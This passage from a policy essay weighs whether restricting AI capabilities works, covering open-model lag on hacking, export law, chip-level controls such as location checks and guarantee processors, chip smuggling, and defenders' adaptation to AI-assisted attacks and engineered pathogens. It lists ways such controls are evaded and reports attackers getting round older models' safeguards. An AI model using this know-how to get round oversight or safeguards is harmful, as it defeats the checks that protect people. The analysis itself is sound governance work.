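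The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than at most other things. If Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, those would have included plenty of programming but little hacking, because Anthropic's filters block hacking requests. In that case, structured access would protect a dangerous ability even when rivals copy the rest of the model. This guess is reasonable, but any such protection was brief. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 substantially more training. Within about three months, the same underlying model's score on Moonshot's hacking test had risen from 33 to 81 percent.

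In December the UK's AISI found that K3.1 Pro had reached the level of Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 had represented the best closed models in June. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the lag behind closed models has broadly held.

The research group Epoch AI found in May that the best open models since January had trailed closed models by an average of four months in general ability. Its estimate for hacking, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

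| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier tests | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Released since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking in simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the release dates |

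Barry's estimate would place GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. That is less alarming than Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. But if K3.1 Pro now matches the newer Mythos 5, the ability that Anthropic withheld in April was available to download within about seven months. Judging by Epoch AI's two figures, hacking ability may also spread a few months more slowly than general ability. Withholding it may be the reason, but the figures come from different models and months, so this is weak evidence.

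### Whether law could stop open release

A government could forbid developers to publish the weights of dangerous models. The United States already uses export controls on AI, for example to order Anthropic to cut off foreigners from Fable 5. In January 2025 the Biden administration also put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control, but exempted weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. US export law generally doesn't cover technology that someone has already published, so using export controls to prevent open release would probably require new rules.

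Those rules would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 an appeals court panel agreed that its source code was protected expression. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the judges decided it. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

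The government can still sometimes restrict the publication of protected speech. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against a magazine for posting code that broke DVD copy protection on its website. The judges accepted that the code was speech, but said the law could still target what it did when someone ran it. A file of weights seems easier to restrict than source code, because programmers read code to learn from it and nobody can read trillions of numbers that way. A narrow rule for models that fail a test for dangerous abilities would therefore have a better chance in court than a general ban on open weights.

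Political support for such a rule is uncertain. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July the White House defended open-weight models even as it accused Moonshot of covert copying. By August the administration seemed to be considering regulating open models because they were becoming almost as capable as closed ones. Restrictions would also hurt some cybersecurity defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after leading American models refused to help.

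An American law also couldn't stop Z.AI, Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing in China. It could make American platforms remove the Chinese companies' models, but copies would remain elsewhere. China's government has promoted open-source AI and hasn't settled whether to make an exception for the most capable models. Open release helps Chinese companies win foreign customers who won't send their data to servers in China. But criminals can use the published models against Chinese networks, which gives the government a reason of its own to set limits.

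### Failure or expiry

Withholding a capability can delay its spread, which would count against premise 4 if the premise meant that withholding achieves nothing. Anthropic kept the public from using Mythos Preview for hacking, and for at least several months nobody could download anything as good, though control over that capability eventually ended.

Developers can meanwhile keep control of newer abilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two closed models completed the institute's hardest simulated network in every finished run. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network the institute gave them. This is an example of the performance effect, since open models had caught up with June's best closed models while OpenAI moved further ahead.

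The value of a temporary lead depends on the danger. Defenders can use the months before an open release to fix software flaws, so that attackers who later get the same model can't exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may be different, because even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped someone design. Control that expires after six months only postpones such harm, unless someone develops a defence in the meantime.

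The delay is short largely because a few well-funded companies train models nearly as capable as the leaders' and then publish them. If those companies stopped publishing, the delay would grow, because smaller developers would have to wait for training costs to fall. In the example of the $100 million model, a group with $10 million would wait about two years instead of six months, and longer if it couldn't get the chips.

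## Compute-level controls

Anthropic can't make Z.AI add a safeguard to GLM-5.3, but both companies' models need chips to run. A rule built into the chips could apply to every model, whether or not its developer cooperated. Premise 5 is that nobody can stop a person who has the weights from running them, because the hardware is ordinary. This is true of a small model that runs on a laptop, but the largest models, for now, need a rack of specialised chips. How well chip controls could work therefore depends on how much hardware a dangerous model needs.

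### Why chips are easier to govern than files

Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments can control computing power, or compute, more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes three properties behind this argument. Compute is detectable, because a big training run needs a large building and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell chips, whereas anyone can read a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model and treat the total as a rough guide to its abilities.

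It also helps that few firms make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A government that won over these firms could change almost every advanced AI chip sold afterwards, though Ansari warns that the period in which this is possible is getting shorter.

The argument for compute-level controls is strongest for large training runs and weakens as jobs get smaller. An electricity company can notice the power used by a data centre, but not by one graphics card in a bedroom.

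### Checks on cloud customers

Companies that rent out chips already record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between the chips. Ansari rates the readiness of 20 possible controls and considers these records usable now. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and they leave out anyone who uses their own chips.

Cloud companies could also check customers' identities as banks do, by asking who owns a business and what it wants the chips for. Ansari rates these checks as near-term. Any one company can carry them out easily, but a customer it turns away can split the work among several others or rent chips in another country. Under one proposal, each company would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

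Chip activity can show what kind of job is running. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work. False alarms could also be a problem. Suppose 1 job in 100 is a training run, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of jobs of either kind. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so about five alarms in six would be false.

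Electricity use is a cruder sign of AI training. The open-weight model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. A data centre's meters would show that load, but a climate simulation can produce the same readings.

### Training thresholds

Some laws single out models by how much computing went into training them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A common estimate of the total is

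operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 405 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. Training a model with 32 billion weights on the same amount of text takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the threshold.

An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 3,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach the threshold. A developer could hardly hide that from the company renting out the chips. Even so, the authorities rely on figures reported by developers. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check them. The United States had its own reporting rules from October 2023, which also covered large groups of connected chips, but President Trump revoked them in January 2025.

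A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold meant for exceptional models soon covers ordinary ones, and some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ operations. But if better methods each year halve the computing needed for a given ability, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using only 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the harmless models but also miss more of the dangerous ones. Distillation also lets a small model gain abilities from a large one whose training doesn't count towards the small model's total.

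### Working out where a chip is

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a seller who ships a chip to Malaysia can't easily tell whether it stays there. A location check measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. A landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.

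Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than half that distance away:

10 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The time a chip takes to reply to a landmark, which is a server at a known location, limits how far away the chip can be. A quick enough reply to a landmark in Singapore shows that the chip isn't in mainland China. A 30-millisecond reply would only place it within 3,000 kilometres, which includes Guangzhou. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel any faster. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually well inside the limit. Replies to several landmarks narrow down the area.

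Nvidia already has software, Fleet Intelligence, that checks where chips are located. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It estimates their location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

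Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research institute, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

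Fleet Intelligence can report a chip in the wrong place but can't turn it off. Mujtaba notes in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that Nvidia confirmed it has no "kill switch". If a smuggler disconnected a chip from the internet, the missing replies would give investigators a reason to visit the data centre where the chip should be, but the chip would keep working.

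### Licences, meters and guarantee processors

A chip that needed a regular licence would stop working if its owner disappeared with it. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip contains 10,000 small security blocks, each controlling circuits that the chip needs. Each block has an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner gets a new licence signed by whoever runs the scheme. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they need less than 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

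By refusing such a licence, an authority could cut off someone running a downloaded model, which the model's developer can't do. But this would also stop everything else running on the chip. If a hospital used the same machines to run an illegal model and to read scans, both would stop.

Metering would give regulators more detail. An H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and power consumption, and a regulator could use them to check how much computing a company had done. But Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and a dishonest owner might tamper with them. Ansari considers adapting them the weakest approach against someone determined to cheat. Even an accurate count would show only how much computing someone did, not what it was for.

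Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more ambitious design that would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way in or out. It could sign statements about the AI chip's work, like the attestations described earlier, and block work that broke a rule.

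If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. It could also blow tiny fuses on the AI chip to disable the chip permanently. To keep the rules and security up to date, the guarantee processor could require a software update about every three months and block the AI chip until the update was installed.

A simple rule could limit how many operations go into training a model. A more complicated one might require regular safety tests during training and a halt if the model became too capable. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a developer could supply a model that runs only on particular devices with its safeguards in place. A foreign government could then use the model privately, with no risk of the developer cutting it off, but couldn't alter or copy it. This would combine permanent access with limits on use, which an ordinary enclave can't do reliably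 when its owner has the time and money to attack it.

None of this exists as a finished product. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is possible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much passing everything through a second processor would slow a chip down. Ansari also cites estimates that controls built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the chips are in use. The total is five and a half to eight years, while open-weight models have recently followed closed ones within months.

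The table compares the main controls.

| Control | What it could reveal or stop | Readiness | How someone might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Large rentals by unapproved customers | Near-term | Divide the work among cloud companies |
| Training thresholds | Large new models with no risk assessment | Law in the EU, based on developers' own figures | Train a smaller model by distillation |
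| Location checks | Chips in the wrong country | Nvidia's software monitors over 100,000 chips | Disconnect the chip |
| Expiring licences | All work on an unlicensed chip | Needs research | Use older chips |
| Workload metering | The amount and type of computing | Cloud records exist, but secure meters on chips need research | Disguise the work or use older chips |
| Guarantee processors | Work that breaks a programmed rule | Needs research | Attack the hardware or use older chips |

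Chips may not need to be completely secure. Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, as the seals on nuclear material do, because a company or government that expects inspectors to find the evidence may decide not to tamper. This could work between countries that allow inspections, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who needed the chip for only a week.

Breaking the lock on one chip does less damage than breaking an enclave that protects weights. One broken enclave is enough to leak a model, whereas an attacker who unlocks one chip gains only the use of that chip and has to repeat the work for each additional one. This advantage disappears if attackers find a flaw in the software that every device uses, or steal the key that signs the licences.

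### Smuggling and the laws against it

On 8 December 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Sam Shao, an electronics executive it accuses of diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly worked for a company called Megaspeed. The indictment added him to an existing case involving employees of the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors say the group showed American inspectors replicas after shipping the real servers to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

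If the allegation is true, the inspectors looked at boxes without authenticating the chips. Requiring a signed reply from each chip would have exposed the replicas, unless the smugglers could relay the inspectors' request to the real chips in China without a noticeable delay.

In March the department charged three people with illegally sending China servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion. That figure comes from *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes an NBC report. If half of that money paid for chips at $25,000 each, it bought 50,000 of them. That many H100s could in theory complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about six days.

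Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a way to check whether advanced AI chips shipped abroad have gone to a forbidden country. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century. Another of the attached bills would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. On the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

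The act might require less than its supporters hope. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lists "periodic" inspections as one of several acceptable methods, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random because owners who know the date can prepare. The alleged use of replicas makes this a serious objection. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

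The chip industry has opposed the act. Its trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the report, but its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable. Some supporters also have money at stake, because three of the companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the act develop location technology.

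Chinese companies don't need to smuggle chips if they can rent them abroad. In November the Commerce Department restricted renting too. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a foreign data centre now needs a licence to supply Chinese firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 points on the scale in US export rules, so the limit would be roughly 760 H100s. Companies also need licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells servers in the region, told Martin that he supports stopping smugglers but that customers who have passed background checks now face another layer of compliance.

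All these measures control where chips are and which companies use them. They may slow Chinese developers, which would weaken premise 4 by putting open-weight models further behind. Chinese models have stayed within months of the leaders despite four years of export controls, but nobody knows how close they would be without those controls. The measures don't stop a person in Texas from removing GLM-5.3's safeguards and running it on legally purchased chips.

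### Models that fit on a home computer

The main technical obstacle to running a large model is memory. Users can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, often with only a small loss of quality. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, the memory needed in gigabytes is half the number of weights in billions:

32 billion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 16 gigabytes

The model also needs some room for its calculations, but a high-end graphics card sold for video games has enough.

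| Model | Memory at four bits per weight | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights | 16 gigabytes | A high-end home graphics card |
| GLM-5.3, 320 billion weights | 160 gigabytes | Three H100 chips |
| One trillion weights | 500 gigabytes | A server with eight H100 chips |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 1,400 gigabytes | About 18 H100 chips, in several servers |

So premise 5 is still partly false for the most capable open models, because a cloud company or chip supplier could refuse to provide the hardware for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 is harder to control because it fits on three H100 chips, which would have cost about $75,000 at early 2025 prices. A small company or a criminal gang could afford that. Some desktop computers with very large memories can also hold it, but they run it much more slowly.

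Small models also keep improving, and they run on graphics cards that people already own. If developers fit today's best hacking abilities into a model with 32 billion weights in 2028, someone could run it on a card bought in 2025. A government requirement for licences in every card sold from now on would not prevent this.

Hardware controls would not cover AI chips already in data centres, because nobody can add a tamper-proof enclosure or new circuits to a chip after selling it. Software updates could add some controls, but owners could refuse to install them. Old chips wear out and use more electricity than new ones for the same work, so their share of the world's computing will fall. Until then, a ban on unlicensed work would mostly affect people who bought new hardware.

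Decentralised training could also get around controls on large data centres. Networks like the one Pluralis ran are still far from the frontier, but they have no single building for a regulator to find.

### Better results without more training

Limits on training don't cover what people do with a finished model. A user can have a model reason for longer before it answers, give it better tools, or run it many times and keep the best result. None of this adds to the operations that the EU's threshold counts.

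Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Suppose each attempt really has a 10 percent chance and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This comes to 65 percent for 10 attempts and 90 percent for 22. A real company might notice the first few failures and shut the attacker out, so the figures fit best where an attacker can practise in private, for example by searching a copy of a program for flaws. In that setting, a patient attacker with a weaker model may do as well as someone with a better one.

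Limits on running models could in principle cover capability gained through longer reasoning and more attempts, because both use more chip time. But an attacker could spread the attempts over several weeks on a few chips. To stop that, a regulator would have to limit small amounts of computing as well as large ones, which would interrupt much more ordinary work.

### Open weights on controlled chips

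Gomes, in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), proposes combining open weights with governance of the hardware that runs them. Gomes argues that restriction alone drives use out of sight, because if a government bans an open model, people can get a copy from abroad and run it where nobody is watching. If they could use it legally on governed hardware, fewer would have a reason to hide.

Two cases provide evidence of this kind of displacement. Chinese developers who couldn't buy Claude at home went through resellers, and Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when American models refused to help it. Both restrictions moved the work to where the original provider could see less of it or none.

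But displacement is rarely complete. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and a ban makes 900 of them give up while 100 find a copy and use it unseen. If the model were legal and monitoring caught 80 percent of the misuse, 200 people would get away with it. The ban works better here, but it would work worse if more than 200 people found a copy. So Gomes's argument holds only when a larger share of people would evade a ban than would escape monitoring. Among people planning mass killings, both shares could be high, since they would try hard to find a copy and to avoid detection.

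The alleged replica servers suggest that legal limits on chips lead smugglers to hide them, just as a ban on a model might lead users to hide it. Chips are still easier to control than weights, because a smuggler has to buy, ship and power every one.

A bigger difficulty is how a chip would recognise a forbidden use. A list of banned models wouldn't work, because even slight fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its fingerprint. A list of approved models would work better, but people could run a modified model only after someone had approved the changes. They could still download and inspect the weights, but would lose much of the freedom to adapt them, which is one of the main reasons to publish weights. The remaining option is to allow any model and have the guarantee processor filter inputs and outputs. As with a filter in an enclave, nobody would be monitoring the filter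 to correct its mistakes.

The proposal also needs hardware that doesn't exist yet. If Gomes's approach means publishing dangerous weights now and adding controls to chips later, people will have years to run those weights on older machines. Waiting until governed chips were common would be safer, but the developers who already publish their models have shown no sign of doing so.

Universal enforcement would be even more intrusive than compulsory attestation on private computers. A government would have to find and register every capable graphics card and make owners install updates, and it could stop any card from working. Many people who accept such control over data centres wouldn't accept it over their home computers.

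Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their devices could govern only the most advanced AI. For small-scale uses, they consider limiting how many chips can work together, while permanently allowing some kinds of work. This would leave most private users unrestricted while making it hard to assemble thousands of chips in secret. But GLM-5.3 runs on three chips, so a limit high enough for ordinary research would not restrict its users either.

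## Governing effects when the model cannot be controlled

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of GLM-5.3, and limits on chips are unlikely to stop a small company from running one. Premise 6 is that nobody can then govern the effects. But besides punishing people who misuse a technology, a society can protect likely targets, restrict the materials a harmful act requires, or make people pay for harm they could have prevented. For example, if a software company had to compensate victims of a flaw it knew about, it would have a good reason to fix it sooner.

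### Adapting to a capability that has spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use "adaptation" to mean measures that reduce the expected harm from a capability without changing what AI can do or who has it. Their everyday example is road safety in Britain, where speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths. They expect controls on AI models to become less practical as training gets cheaper and more developers appear.

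Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish three ways to respond. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance by keeping staff contact details private or by punishing offenders. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, perhaps by training staff or by requiring a colleague's approval to open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage afterwards. For example, spare systems and rapid repair plans limit the damage when hackers attack a power station.

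A simple formula shows how these fit together:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

Avoidance lowers the first number, defence the second and remedy the third. Because the three are multiplied together, halving each would cut the expected harm to an eighth, so a society can greatly reduce harm with measures that are each far from perfect.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, objects in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. The plan has to restrict a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, but she argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. She compares this to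 a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would instead treat the lag between closed and open models as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She still favours keeping the leading models private for a while, since this lengthens the buffer, and she wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities so that defenders can start preparing earlier. Restricted access and adaptation therefore work best together, and Project Glasswing was an attempt to combine them.

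Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He liked these partly because people can use them to protect themselves without putting a central authority in charge of everyone. It isn't always clear which side a technology favours, though. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first.

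Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today". They also expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI.

If organisations change slowly, defenders may lose more time than attackers, which is a problem for anyone relying on adaptation. A hospital has to test a software update, get it approved and find a time to restart its machines, while a criminal gang can try a new tool immediately. Kapoor and colleagues propose reforming institutions so that they can adapt, and have founded a research organisation to work out how.

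### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Early access helps defenders only if they finish their work before the lag runs out. For a flaw in a program that hospitals use, the work has five steps:

1. Someone finds the flaw, increasingly with AI.
2. An expert or another program verifies that it is real and serious.
3. The finder discloses it privately to the people who maintain the program.
4. The maintainers write a patch, test it and publish it.
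5. Each hospital installs the patch on its own machines.

Suppose the lag is 26 weeks and the first four steps take 12. Hospitals then have 14 weeks for the last step. If they update half of the remaining machines every four weeks, about 9 percent, or about 9,000 out of 100,000, will still be vulnerable when attackers get an equally good model.

Publishing a patch also gives defenders a second, shorter deadline, because they must install it before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. Attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong, so they no longer need a model good enough to find the flaw.

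In June, Anthropic's partners in Glasswing were finding flaws faster than people could verify and repair them. By the autumn, software makers were publishing fixes unusually fast. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in one month.

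Installing patches now appears to be the main bottleneck. In November the United States had a series of technology failures that grounded flights and disrupted banks and communications. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports that Senator Mark Warner and other lawmakers blamed the pressure to fix so many flaws at once. Trump administration officials also pointed to patching and said they had no evidence of cyberattacks, but they didn't say that AI had found the flaws. The director of national intelligence called the incidents unrelated. These accounts come from politicians and officials rather than technical investigations, so the link with AI is plausible but unproven.

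Hospitals and banks can't solve this just by installing patches faster. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, former security officials told DiMolfetta (2026) that rushing can increase the risk of downtime. Many organisations also depend on ageing computers, which were not designed for today's threats, as Geller (2026) points out in *‘What the hell is going on?’*. But waiting to patch may let an attacker in. Congressman Jim Himes accepted that faster patching might cause more outages but told reporters it was still vital.

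The outages came about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then, people could download a model with comparable hacking ability, and organisations were still rushing to install fixes. Some of those fixes were probably for flaws that newer models had found. Even so, the first adaptation buffer for advanced hacking seems to have ended before defenders had finished.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

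On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers were using software that security testers had designed to check their clients' defences. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted models. The software quickly tests everything a target has connected to the internet. Some victims suffered outages, and attackers took control of others' systems.

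These attacks required little skill. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described one on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an AI agent only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw. Loui said many attackers were using older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

However, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that the AI-driven attacks it had seen exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all of them. The attacks were also easy to detect, because software that tries everything leaves many traces. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that future tools may be stealthier.

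This is good evidence against premise 6 for the kind of attack the NCSC described. Nobody could withdraw the open models, but an organisation could protect itself without knowing which model an attacker had. The resold access also shows that keeping a model on a company's servers wouldn't have prevented all the attacks.

But preventable attacks still do harm when organisations don't prevent them. Attackers using one of these tools reportedly broke into the European Commission in October, so the victims weren't only small firms without security staff. The NCSC also learns mainly about attacks that someone notices and reports, so its sample may contain too many attacks that are easy to detect.

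These attacks also did not test how well defenders can cope with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Earlier in November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with discoveries. The attacks are consistent with that observation if attackers were mostly using AI to find old, neglected weaknesses more quickly.

### What stronger models may change

OpenAI's two Astra models have since solved Zero Energy, the hardest of the simulated networks from Britain's AISI. AISI gave it stronger security controls than The Last Ones and didn't deliberately leave a way in, but the models found routes that its designers hadn't planned.

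KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. At that price, attacking 1,000 similar networks would cost $168,000, so an attacker would have little need to choose targets carefully. Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve the test until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

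Good security practice might still have stopped these models in a real company. The network followed many recommended practices, but it had no security team to notice and respond to the intrusion. It was also smaller than most corporate networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought the latest models could possibly, or even probably, compromise some British corporate networks, especially those that don't meet basic standards.

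The next adaptation buffer has already begun, because OpenAI still controls the Astra models and the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. The agency wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours and to disconnect old systems that they can't patch or monitor. Disconnecting a machine is especially useful because it protects against remote attacks even through flaws that nobody has found yet, so defenders don't have to patch those flaws before attackers exploit them.

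Defenders can also use AI, but having a better model than the attacker may not be enough. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. Toner thinks the best models can defend against weaker ones to some extent, provided someone has built them into the products organisations use.

### Engineered pathogens

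Biology is a harder test of premise 6. With software, defenders can run the new model on their own code and find many of the flaws that attackers would find. They can't do the same for a virus that someone might design, because they don't know which virus it will be. Scientists can't develop a vaccine against a specific new virus until they have identified it, and by then people may already be ill.

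| | Software flaw | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Defenders can search their own code for flaws | Defenders may not know what to prepare for |
| Delivering a fix | Copy a patch to each machine | Test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or treatment |
| One successful attack | Usually harms one organisation, but can spread | May start an epidemic |
| Recovery | Restore systems from backups | Nobody can reverse deaths |

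Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, but AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones at hacking by only four to seven months. The lag in biology may be longer or shorter, but waiting for a specific vaccine would waste that time either way.

Toner's suggestions therefore include measures that work against many diseases. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, monitor for outbreaks, develop broad antiviral drugs and a universal flu vaccine, and build factories that can quickly produce whatever treatment is needed. She stresses that she isn't an expert in biosecurity and offers these as examples. Most would also help in a natural pandemic, which makes them easier to justify than defences that help only against AI. But they take years to build, and Toner wrote in 2025 that the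 buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens.

Partial controls also help less here, as Bostrom argued. Suppose 20 groups each have a 5 percent chance of causing a pandemic. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent. If better policing halves the number of groups and better screening halves each group's chance, the risk falls to about 22 percent. Similar measures might cut a country's losses from hacking to a quarter of their usual level, which it could tolerate, but a 22 percent chance of an engineered pandemic would still be too high.

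These numbers are illustrative, and the real chances may be far lower. An attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and experience with experiments. Advice from a model doesn't provide these, and someone who has all three may not need the model. Kapoor and colleagues argue that human and organisational limits slow the effects of AI, and those limits also slow a terrorist group.

### Screening orders for DNA

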